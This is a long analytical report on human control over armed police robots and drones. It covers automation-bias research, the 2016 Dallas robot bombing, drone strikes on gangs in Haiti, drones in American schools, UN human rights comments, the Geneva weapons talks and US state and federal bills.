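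No real robot could be flawless in this way, because even the robber may not know whether he will fire. At best, a machine could estimate the odds correctly. Suppose it correctly estimates a 40 per cent chance that he will kill the cashier. Shooting him now would certainly kill him and carry a 5 per cent risk of killing her.

If only the cashier's life counts, the robot should fire, because that reduces her risk of dying from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. If both lives count equally, it should wait, because firing leads to 1.05 deaths on average and waiting leads to 0.4. If the robber's life is worth *w* times hers, firing is better only if *w* + 0.05 is less than 0.4, so his life must count for less than 35 per cent of hers.

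No treaty specifies such a number, or how likely a killing must be before it counts as imminent. Better sensors would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how much the robber's life should count. An officer at the door answers it by deciding whether to shoot, usually without choosing a number. With an autonomous robot, somebody has to choose the number beforehand, without knowing who the robber will be.

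## What human control means in practice

Suppose an officer sits in a van outside a bank and has to approve each shot before a robot inside fires it. She controls the robot's use of lethal force only if she can find out what is happening in the bank, think about it, and refuse.

### What the officer needs

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, later gave one of the more exact accounts of it. He held that a commander must know the situation around the target at the time of the attack and be able to react if it changes. She must think actively about whether the target is the right one, whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and she must have enough time to do so. She must also be able to call off the attack quickly.

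Sharkey was writing about war. A police officer also needs the authority to refuse, and somebody must be responsible for the result. Control at the bank therefore requires current information, time to judge, authority to refuse, a working means to stop the robot, and responsibility afterwards.

The officer needs a live view of who is beside and behind the robber. A close-up of his hands is not enough, however sharp, because the cashier might be standing just outside the frame. The officer's authority to refuse a shot is weaker than it looks if her superiors would discipline her for blocking a correct shot but never for approving a wrong one, because she will learn to approve. The robot should hold its fire if it loses radio contact, because she can then no longer order it to stop.

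The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. People control a system if it responds to the reasons that matter to them and to the relevant facts, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. Under this test, a person at the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. They are right that having someone there is not sufficient, and their test usefully extends to designers and trainers. Their case for leaving that person out is less convincing, because the robot would first have to recognise a surrender or a bluff, and people do not yet know how to make it do that reliably.

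### How many seconds approval takes

Suppose the robot marks a man on the officer's screen. She needs three seconds before she presses anything: half a second to find him, a second to see what he is holding, another second to check who is near him, and half a second to see whether he is still threatening anyone. These times and the ones below are plausible guesses.

| Who decides | Time available | What the officer can do with it |
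|---|---|---|
| Officer fires at the door | She has watched throughout; the shot follows 0.5 seconds after her decision | Check continuously; a walking hostage moves 0.7 metres before the shot |
| Officer fires by remote control | The same, plus 0.3 seconds of delay on the link | Check continuously; the hostage moves 1.1 metres |
| Robot waits for approval during a five-second countdown | 5 seconds | Complete the check, with 2 seconds to spare |
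| Robot waits for approval when a robber suddenly raises a gun | 1 second | Find him and glance at his hand |
| Robot fires after 1 second unless she vetoes the shot | 1 second | The same, but if she does nothing it fires |
| Robot fires by itself 40 seconds after she sends it in | None | Nothing, unless she can still switch it off |

The operator can make a real decision about whether to approve a shot during the countdown, but when she has only one second, her approval is a formality because she has not had time to look behind the robber. She knows that if she refuses every shot she has not checked, a hostage might die while the robot waits.

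The veto puts her in a worse position. With one second to act, she can stop every shot or allow every shot, but she has no time to judge the man on the screen. The police could make the robot wait longer before firing, but a delay long enough for a proper check would remove most of its speed, which is its main advantage over a remote-controlled robot.

The same thing can happen gradually if she has too much to do. If she supervises four robots and each marks somebody every ten seconds, she has two and a half seconds for each mark, half a second less than she needs, even though nobody has told her to hurry.

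More time does not always solve the problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

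### Deferring to the machine

Psychologists call this habit automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59 per cent of them, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid prompted students to take an action that the other instruments showed was wrong, about 65 per cent took it.

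A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues came closer to the decision at the bank. Volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile at the people in it. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

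Holbrook's volunteers were not trained officers, and no lives were at stake, although the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike causes. The task was a memory test under great uncertainty, where listening to a second opinion is reasonable. But all the volunteers had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, which many people would suggest as a safeguard, and most still deferred to the robot.

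A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce a hostage's protection. Suppose the robot wrongly marks 100 hostages as robbers over many sieges, and an officer notices that something is wrong in 70 of those cases. If she gives way to the robot in 60 per cent of the 70, she blocks 28 of the wrong shots and lets 72 go ahead, compared with 30 if she never gave way.

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people, including civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But an officer who trusts a robot only as much as she trusts her colleagues may still trust it too much. At Stockton, officers fired because the people next to them were firing.

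Reviewers at Baltimore County's schools overruled the software within two minutes when it mistook Taki Allen's crisp packet for a gun. They had time, were in no danger, and had seen thousands of false alarms. A more accurate system could weaken this kind of human review. An officer who has seen the robot get 500 marks right has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, so the police would have to plant errors in her training to keep her looking for them.

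Making people responsible for the outcome also seems to help. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding an officer responsible after a shooting may therefore improve her decision, provided she knows beforehand that she will have to explain it.

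### Dallas: a bomb at the end of a corridor

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire at the end of a march in Dallas protesting killings by police. He killed five police officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. Officers chased him into a college building and trapped him on the second floor.

Negotiators talked to him for about two hours. According to David Brown, the city's police chief, Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had shot and said he wanted to kill more. He also claimed to have planted bombs. Brown asked his officers for a plan that would not send any of them down the corridor, and he later said they had improvised one in 15 to 20 minutes. They put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot by remote control to the other side of a wall from Johnson, and detonated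 the explosive in the early hours of 8 July, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

Brown said the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger, and that he would do the same again. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved. Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, told *The Atlantic* he doubted that the method mattered legally once the police may lawfully use lethal force. A sniper with a clear view could probably have shot Johnson without much controversy.

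The strongest criticism is that the killing was unnecessary. Johnson was in a corner, had no hostages, and could hardly shoot anyone who stayed out of his line of fire. Heyns would have asked whom Johnson was about to kill within seconds. The law professor Elizabeth Joh argued after the shooting that danger to officers is a much weaker reason to kill when a robot can take their place. The police could have used the robot to deliver gas or a camera, or they could have waited. Brown could answer that Johnson had just killed five people and said he had bombs. Those facts make the threat more serious, but they do not show that he was about to act on it. American law applies a less strict test of imminence than Heyns did.

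Humans were in control in Dallas. The police knew where Johnson was, had hours to think, and could have stopped the robot at any point before the explosion. Brown could have refused the plan, and he publicly took responsibility. People can meet every condition of control and still kill someone they might have arrested. No bystander died in the explosion, but a bomb hurts anyone close enough to it, and the same plan would have been indefensible with eighteen hostages in the corridor.

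### Haiti: pilots who watch until the explosion

Criminal gangs control large parts of Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti. Since 1 March 2025, a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has attacked them with small explosive drones. It works with Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, a former American Navy SEAL. According to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), the pilots wear closed goggles and see through the drone's camera until it explodes, so these are remote-controlled weapons.

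The strikes killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026). The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. Operations killed 8.8 people on average, and the deadliest killed 57. Il Post reported that in Ukraine, where soldiers fly thousands of similar drones each month, the usual toll is one person per drone. It suggested that Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods explain much of the difference.

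On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex where the leader of the Simon Pelé gang was preparing to hand out presents to children for his birthday. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people outside the gang, nine of them children aged between 3 and 12. But the United Nations Integrated Office in Haiti (BINUH) recorded four children killed and nine injured that day, in its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* for July to September 2025.

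BINUH publishes a count every three months of "members of the population", meaning residents with no links to gangs, whom the strikes killed or injured:

| Period | Residents killed or injured | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 39 | 20 |
| October–December 2025, including gunfire from helicopters | 32 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 69 | 5 |
| April–June 2026 | 9 | 6 |
| July–September 2026 | 14 | at least 2 |

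The 2026 figures come from BINUH's May and August statements and from Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026). The broadcaster's summary does not specify that all fourteen victims in the last row were unconnected to gangs. In March 2026 a drone fell into the courtyard of a house in Martissant and seriously injured two girls, aged seven and nine, who lived there.

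On these figures, the drones harmed proportionally fewer bystanders than police on foot. In the last quarter of 2025, BINUH recorded 789 people killed or injured in ground operations, including 147 residents without gang links (19 per cent). Subtracting the ground operations from the total leaves 590 people killed or injured from the air, including 32 such residents (5 per cent). A pilot who watches her target until the explosion may well hit fewer passers-by than officers in a gunfight, whose stray bullets go through walls.

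This comparison is less favourable to the drones than it looks. BINUH has limited access to the places where people are killed, and somebody has to decide which of the dead belonged to a gang. More importantly, belonging to a gang does not by itself make it lawful to kill someone. Human Rights Watch examined seven videos of drones attacking people and vehicles. Some of the people were armed, but none appeared to be committing violence or posing an imminent threat to life. If the videos are typical, most of the other 558 people were also victims of unlawful force.

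That conclusion depends on which body of law applies. Human Rights Watch, BINUH and the UN human rights office all apply human rights law. The UN office's head, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in 2025 that most of the strikes were likely unlawful, as Farge reported for Reuters. In *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*, from the UN's Geneva office (UNOG), his spokesperson Marta Hurtado said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as "targeted killings" of people the attackers had identified in advance. She added that private contractors have the same human rights obligations as the police.

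Lawyers have not settled whether the fighting with Haiti's gangs, especially their Viv Ansanm coalition, amounts to an armed conflict. *Haiti’s Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold*, published by the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, considers this question. An article in the San Juan Daily Star in June 2025 suggested that the violence was probably intense enough, which leaves open whether the gangs are sufficiently organised. Even if humanitarian law applied, the task force would have to show that the harm it expected to children at a birthday party was not excessive.

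The pilots could steer the drones and could presumably turn them away, but much else that control requires was missing. In *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), the Haitian human rights group RNDDH criticised poor coordination between the task force and the police. It also accused the authorities of squandering the money for the intelligence service, which left them less able to locate gang bases and avoid killing innocent people. A drone's camera shows the pilot a crowd outside a sports complex but not why the crowd is there, and someone on the ground could have told the pilot about the presents.

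By early 2026 BINUH had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths caused by the security forces' operations or the company. Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the government to clarify who was operating the drones and under what legal framework. Without knowing who gives the orders, outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot may refuse one.

Supporters of the drones can point to some gains. A clergyman who has long lived in Haiti told Il Post that the drones had helped police capture a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. Strikes had slowed by December because gangs had left some of the central districts that the task force attacked most often. But Salvadoran troops, who arrived in late October, now use explosive drones too, and three of the troops died when a drone they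 were handling exploded by accident.

### Drones in American school corridors

Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed using drones against school shooters in June 2022, nine days after a gunman murdered nineteen children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. A human operator would have flown each drone and fired its electric-shock weapon. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, promised that people would make every decision to use force and take responsibility for it.

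That promise did not satisfy Axon's ethics board. Most of its members had voted a few weeks earlier against even a limited trial with police, and nine resigned after the announcement. Smith paused the project within days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, mentioned the pause in June 2026 but did not say that Axon had resumed or cancelled the project, so the project's current status is unclear.

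A start-up in Austin, Texas, called Campus Guardian Angel has since taken up the idea without the Taser. Its drones are about the size of a pizza. They can make piercing noises, fire pepper balls and ram an attacker at high speed, according to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026). Florida and Georgia each set aside about $550,000 to try them in a total of eight schools.

By the start of the school year in August 2026, the company had put about 40 drones into Deltona High School in Florida, in 13 boxes around places such as the canteen, gym and auditorium. LaGrone, in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*, reported that workers were finishing installations there and at two other Florida high schools, and that the state had found money for three more districts. Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, described Deltona in October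 as the first high school to try the system. Georgia had not chosen its five schools by early May, according to Demir (2026) in *US states test drones to respond to school shootings*. At the end of August, Martin (2026), in *3 states are testing out drones*, still described schools in Georgia, Florida and Colorado as planning to deploy the drones. As of May, nobody had used them in a real shooting, according to Blad.

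The pilots sit in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from Deltona, and several of them used to race drones competitively. When a teacher presses a panic button, they aim to respond within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one member of the crew tracks the attacker, another watches the school's cameras and picks the best views, and another finds the school's police officer. They work with a tactical commander, who usually has experience of hostage rescues. Four others talk to the police and the teachers.

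This arrangement meets several conditions of control better than a lone officer with a screen could. Nobody has to fly a drone and keep track of the bystanders at once. But 15 seconds is little time to find one armed person among 1,800 students, especially if several teachers in different rooms have pressed their buttons. Deltona also has its own armed protectors, and the crew must not mistake one of them for the attacker. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen in past attacks have moved so fast that they could be in another part of the building by the time anyone had located them. The drones can't get through a closed door unless somebody opens it.

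EFF objected mainly to the risk to bystanders. It argued that a drone in a chaotic corridor could easily hurt a pupil or someone trying to help, and that an attacker shooting at a small, fast drone could hit people running away behind it. The demonstrations, which mostly involved drones crashing into stationary mannequins, left it unclear whether the drones could see what was behind them.

The objection is plausible, but how much it matters depends on what the attacker is already doing. If he is shooting pupils, almost anything that makes him look away is likely to help, as the virtual-reality study of school shooters suggests. The bigger danger is a false alarm. A crew that rammed a boy holding a crisp packet would injure someone who posed no threat. If the crew had promised to act within 15 seconds, it would have far less time to discover the mistake than the reviewers in Baltimore County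 had.

### What distance changes

In Dallas, Haiti and Deltona, the person making the decision was out of the attacker's reach. Distance can give an operator time. An officer facing a gun at the bank's door may have half a second before she must shoot or risk being shot, whereas from the van she can use all five seconds of the robber's countdown.

It can also make killing easier. Brown did not want to send officers down the corridor, and without the robot he would probably have had to keep talking to Johnson or find another way to reach him. In Haiti, operations nearly doubled from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and 21 January. Distance may not have caused the increase, since the government was stepping up its whole campaign against the gangs. But officers on foot would have had to fight their way deep into gang territory to kill so many people there, and the danger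 would have limited how often they tried. Drones removed that limit, and no legal limit replaced it.

The police can keep the extra time and guard against the temptation if they settle the rules before the robot goes in. They could forbid shots in the robot's defence and require the officer in the van to name the person who will die if she does not shoot. They could also assign a second officer to track the eighteen hostages and the people on the pavement, and give that officer the power to block the shot. Neither officer would be in danger, so if they could not account for somebody, they could hold fire and move the robot to look for him with its camera.

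## What the rules now say about armed police machines

No treaty expressly requires a human to decide when the police shoot someone. Two expert bodies that interpret human rights treaties have come close to stating such a rule, but their texts do not bind governments directly. Diplomats in Geneva are drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but under a treaty about war. In the United States, legislators have mostly tried to keep weapons off police robots, whether a person or a machine would fire them.

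### The condition in General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, publishes general comments on how it interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In General Comment No. 36, its 2018 comment on the right to life, the Committee wrote that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop and deploy these weapons, whether in war or in "times of peace", before someone has shown that using them would respect the right to life and the rest of international law.

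The words "times of peace" make the paragraph apply to the police. The Committee set a condition for using these weapons rather than banning them, and the paragraph does not mention human control. Under this condition, the police should not send a robot into the bank until someone has shown that it would kill only when the Covenant allows it. After that, they could send it in even if no officer approves any of its shots. Heyns would have called this a pragmatic objection to such robots, since better technology could overcome it.

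The Committee did not specify who must show that a weapon conforms, or how strong the evidence must be. A manufacturer's own results would hardly be enough. In a later comment on policing assemblies, the Committee wrote that states must ensure strict independent testing of all weapons. If the same standard applied at the bank, testers would have to check whether the robot could find a gun, recognise a surrender and tell when a killing was seconds away, and present software would probably fail those tests.

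The paragraph doesn't restrict remote-controlled weapons in the same way. An officer in a van could use a robot to shoot the robber during his countdown if the ordinary conditions for lethal force were met.

### The ban in General Comment 37

The UN Human Rights Committee went further in General Comment No. 37 (2020), on the right of peaceful assembly. Heyns, by then a member, led the drafting. The Committee wrote that states must never use fully autonomous weapons for law enforcement during an assembly. It described these as systems that, once deployed, can use lethal force against participants "without meaningful human intervention". It warned that remote-controlled weapons may escalate tensions, allowed their use "only with great caution", and held the state fully responsible for them.

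The Committee's discussion of the draft on 7 November 2019 helps explain why it treated the two kinds of weapon differently. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), Heyns told his colleagues that the text did not bar drones because they might be tolerable in situations such as hostage-takings. Another member, Gentian Zyberi, was unsure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reports that the members agreed that no fully autonomous weapons were available yet, but that the text should still prohibit their use at assemblies.

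The draft they discussed that day covered "lethal or less-lethal force", but the final prohibition covers only lethal force. It would therefore not cover a robot that chose for itself which demonstrators to shock or gas. Heyns had dropped the word "lethal" from his own definition in 2014 to avoid this kind of gap. Other parts of the comment would still restrict such a robot. For example, police must normally give a warning and use no more force than they need, and they may use tear gas only as a last resort.

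A bank robbery is not an assembly, so the ban does not protect the robbers or the hostages. If protesters gathered outside the bank, the police could not use an autonomous gun against them, but inside the bank the same gun would be subject to the less strict condition in General Comment 36. The difference makes some sense as a safeguard against abuse, because governments have more motive to shoot protesters than bank customers. It makes less sense if the worry is that machines misjudge people. At an assembly, as elsewhere, police may fire at someone only to confront an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and a robot may be no better at recognising such a threat in a banking hall than on a street.

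### How much a general comment binds

The Covenant binds the 175 states that have joined it. A general comment is the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, which governments can disagree with. When the Committee published General Comment 36, the UN described it as "legal guidance", according to IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018). Yuval Shany, then the Committee's chair, called it "rich and authoritative".

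In a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant. But nobody can sue a police force simply for breaching a general comment. If a robot shot the cashier, her family would have to argue that the state had violated the Covenant itself. They could complain to the Committee only if the state had accepted its complaints procedure, which some states, including the United States, have not.

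### The African Commission and the Council of Europe

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, came closer to a general rule. In its General Comment No. 3 (2015), it wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". According to Just Security, this sentence appears among remarks on weapons used in hostilities. In the same comment, the Commission says that human rights rules on law enforcement govern violence outside hostilities, such as riots.

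A government could therefore argue, though weakly, that the sentence applies only to war. The wording covers "any" machine autonomy, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights repeated it in 2021 in the preamble to Resolution 473, which concerns artificial intelligence and robotics more generally. It would also be strange to require human control in war, where the law permits killing fairly freely, but not in policing, where the law permits killing only to save a life.

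The sentence would allow an officer at a bank in an African city to fire by remote control, but would rule out a robot that decided for itself whether to fire. A robot that waited for an officer's approval would be a borderline case. If she had one second to approve the shot, her control would hardly be meaningful. The Commission also wrote "should", and its general comments, like the UN Committee's, interpret a binding treaty but are not treaties themselves.

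The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe addressed autonomous weapons in Resolution 2485, adopted in January 2023. Its members, who are national legislators, considered European human rights law as well as the law of war, and called for international rules that would keep weapons under human control. The Assembly can only make recommendations to governments. They are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, whose test of absolute necessity would apply to a robot's shot, but the Convention doesn't specify who must make the decision to fire.

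The European Union has a narrower but binding rule. Under its 2024 AI Act, police who use live face recognition in a public place, including the public area of a bank, may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. The rule would make it unlawful to shoot a man just because his face matched a wanted robber's, but it would not clearly prohibit a robot from firing because it detected a gun in his hand.

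### Why the Geneva talks leave policing out

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which originally applied only to wars between states and a few similar conflicts. In 2001 its parties agreed to extend it to civil wars, but the same amendment excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The convention therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bank robbery, whatever weapons the police use.

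The parties could close this gap. The amended article lets later protocols set their own scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could also cover policing. So far the talks have tended to leave policing out. The expert group's 2023 mandate was to prepare elements of an agreement "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", a limit much like the one that kept police use out of the first meeting in 2014.

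The group spent the next three years on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. By 2025 the draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* listed Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC among its supporters. "Context-appropriate" lets the required control vary, for instance between a warship's missile defences and a robot in a crowded building. But two governments can both accept the phrase and still disagree about whether a person must approve each shot.

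After 30 days of formal meetings, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. He said the human control was meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

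That purpose limits how far the requirement could protect anyone in the bank. If police regulations copied the Geneva text, an officer would be in charge of the robot, but she would check its shots against the rules of war instead of the stricter test for police.

The Austrian delegate told the same meeting that the report was well below her country's expectations. A few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still thought the text was a solid enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

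### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States instead suggested spending five years on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

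A compromise gives government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They will also recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the compromise a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate".

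The decision does not yet require human control of any weapon. The experts will work under the same convention, so whatever they produce will not cover police use unless the parties choose a wider scope. That would be difficult, because the parties decide by consensus and some doubt that even the wartime rules are necessary.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already applies to these weapons. It added that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The argument from existing law is fairly strong for policing too, since human rights law already forbids killing the wrong person with a robot. But a family can invoke that law only after someone has died, while a rule requiring human control is meant to prevent the death. The argument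 for letting each state choose its own methods is weaker, because a government could then decide that an officer with one second to veto a shot counts as human control.

The campaigners mainly want two things that the expert text lacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and warned that states concentrating on compliance with international law risked playing down the wider importance of human control. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with unpredictable ones. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology could not fix this. Her objection is one of principle, so it would apply equally to a police robot that never made a mistake.

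A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might still exempt the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it to control riots. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines forbids its members to use them "under any circumstances". A treaty modelled on the landmine ban would stop police from using an autonomous gun in the bank, while one that copied the tear gas exception might let them use it there even if armies could not use it in battle.

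### Other routes to a treaty

The UN General Assembly is a more promising place to discuss police use, because any member state can take part and no single state can block a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists human rights law among the subjects that earlier talks had overlooked and the Assembly could now consider. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries attended the consultations in May 2025 and considered machines that kill in policing as well as on the battlefield.

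A resolution of the Assembly cannot create a binding treaty, but it can set up negotiations for one. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiating an instrument. By August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, so some of the 163 may prefer guidelines.

The coalition also pointed out that negotiations within the weapons convention can begin without consensus. If any party proposes a protocol in writing and a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That would be just enough, though some might hesitate to start without the major military powers. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

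### San Francisco changes its mind

The Fourth Amendment requires shootings by American police to be objectively reasonable, but it does not require that a person fire the weapon. City councils and state legislatures have therefore had to decide whether police may put weapons on robots.

A 2021 California law requires police to get their local government's approval for policies on military equipment. In San Francisco, a routine inventory under this law became a public dispute. The city's police had 12 working remote-controlled robots, which they typically used to defuse bombs or inspect dangerous places, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). None had been used to attack anyone. The proposed policy would have let police use a robot to kill when someone's life was at imminent risk and the risk outweighed any other available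 option. A police spokesman said the department had no specific plan to do so and would need to only in a "rare and exceptional circumstance".

Before the vote, EFF warned of "mission creep", in which police acquire equipment for extreme emergencies and then use it in ordinary work. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, after adding that officers must first try or rule out other tactics and that only a few senior officers could authorise a killing. A week later, after protests, the supervisors voted to prohibit lethal use temporarily and sent the policy back to a committee.

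The approved version would have allowed the officer in the van to kill the robber during his countdown. But the police expected to use explosives rather than guns, and a bomb could not have killed him without harming the cashier beside him. The policy was written for remote-controlled robots and did not address autonomous ones. It required a senior officer to authorise lethal force, but she could have done so before a robot went in, so a human would not necessarily have decided on each shot. The later prohibition avoided this problem by banning killing by either kind of robot.

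### New York, Massachusetts and California

New York City's police have a policy against arming their robots, but the department could change it without the council's consent. In 2026 council member Jennifer Gutiérrez proposed a law to make the ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Her bill would forbid police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, but it would not apply to drones. It would stop police from sending a tracked robot with a gun into the bank, whoever controlled it, but not from flying in a small drone with the same gun.

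The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would cover both civilians and police. It would ban making, selling and using armed robots, as well as using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. People harmed by a violation could sue. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes legal analysis, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and in June 2026 it was with the Senate's Ways and Means Committee. The formal session was due to end on 31 July, and it is unclear whether the Senate acted in time.

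Mondaq described exceptions that would let police use robots in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal and emergencies involving imminent threats. A robber counting down with a gun to a cashier's head is clearly an imminent threat. Mondaq's summary does not make clear whether the wording of the exception would let police kill him with a robot or only send one in to distract him. The summary also does not mention any requirement that a person fire the weapon.

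The Massachusetts bill would also require police to report periodically on their use of robots. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, said that under the original proposal police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. These rules would help people find out what police robots do, but they would not affect the shot at the bank, because a hostage-taking is an emergency.

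In 2024 California's legislature unanimously passed a stricter bill, AB 2681, which would have made it an offence to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. The bill deliberately contained no exception for police, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Mondaq, he said it would have restricted potentially beneficial police uses of robots.

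Newsom had a reasonable point about robots that might save hostages without killing anyone. A ban on every weapon could prevent police from using a robot to drive a gunman back with pepper spray, depending on how the law defines a weapon. An exception for only such devices would have met this concern without allowing guns. An exception for police was again the main source of tension when California legislators considered a new bill on consumer robots in April 2025, according to Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025).

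Among other state proposals, a New York bill was aimed at civilians, while a Montana bill would also have applied to local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

Some states restrict armed police drones. Since 2015, North Dakota has barred state agencies from authorising drones with lethal weapons, but not those with less-lethal ones. Virginia forbids state and local agencies to deploy weaponised drones except at a few sites. Police in either state could not lawfully fly an armed drone into the bank, but these drone laws would not stop them from sending in an armed, tracked ground robot.

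### Federal proposals

In January 2026 congressional negotiators added a clause on drones to a spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security. It would have barred the department from using its funds to buy long-range drones with "kinetic capabilities", meaning missiles or similar weapons, or to arm the ones it had. The negotiators had in mind the Coast Guard, which was buying MQ-9B drones, a type of large aircraft that the military can arm with missiles. According to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones*, the Coast Guard had shared no plans to arm them, and the negotiators wanted the drones to stay unarmed.

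The first version would accidentally have applied to the Pentagon too, because it covered money in "this Act or any other act". The House corrected the error, but the bill then faced difficulty in the Senate after Homeland Security personnel killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January. Roll Call wrote that the clause would probably survive if Congress rewrote the bill. It is unclear whether the clause became law.

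Even if it did, it would not affect the bank robbery, because the clause covers long-range aircraft belonging to one federal department, and city police would be using a small robot. It would matter more for suspected smugglers at sea, since it would stop the Coast Guard from arming its own drones for strikes like the military's.

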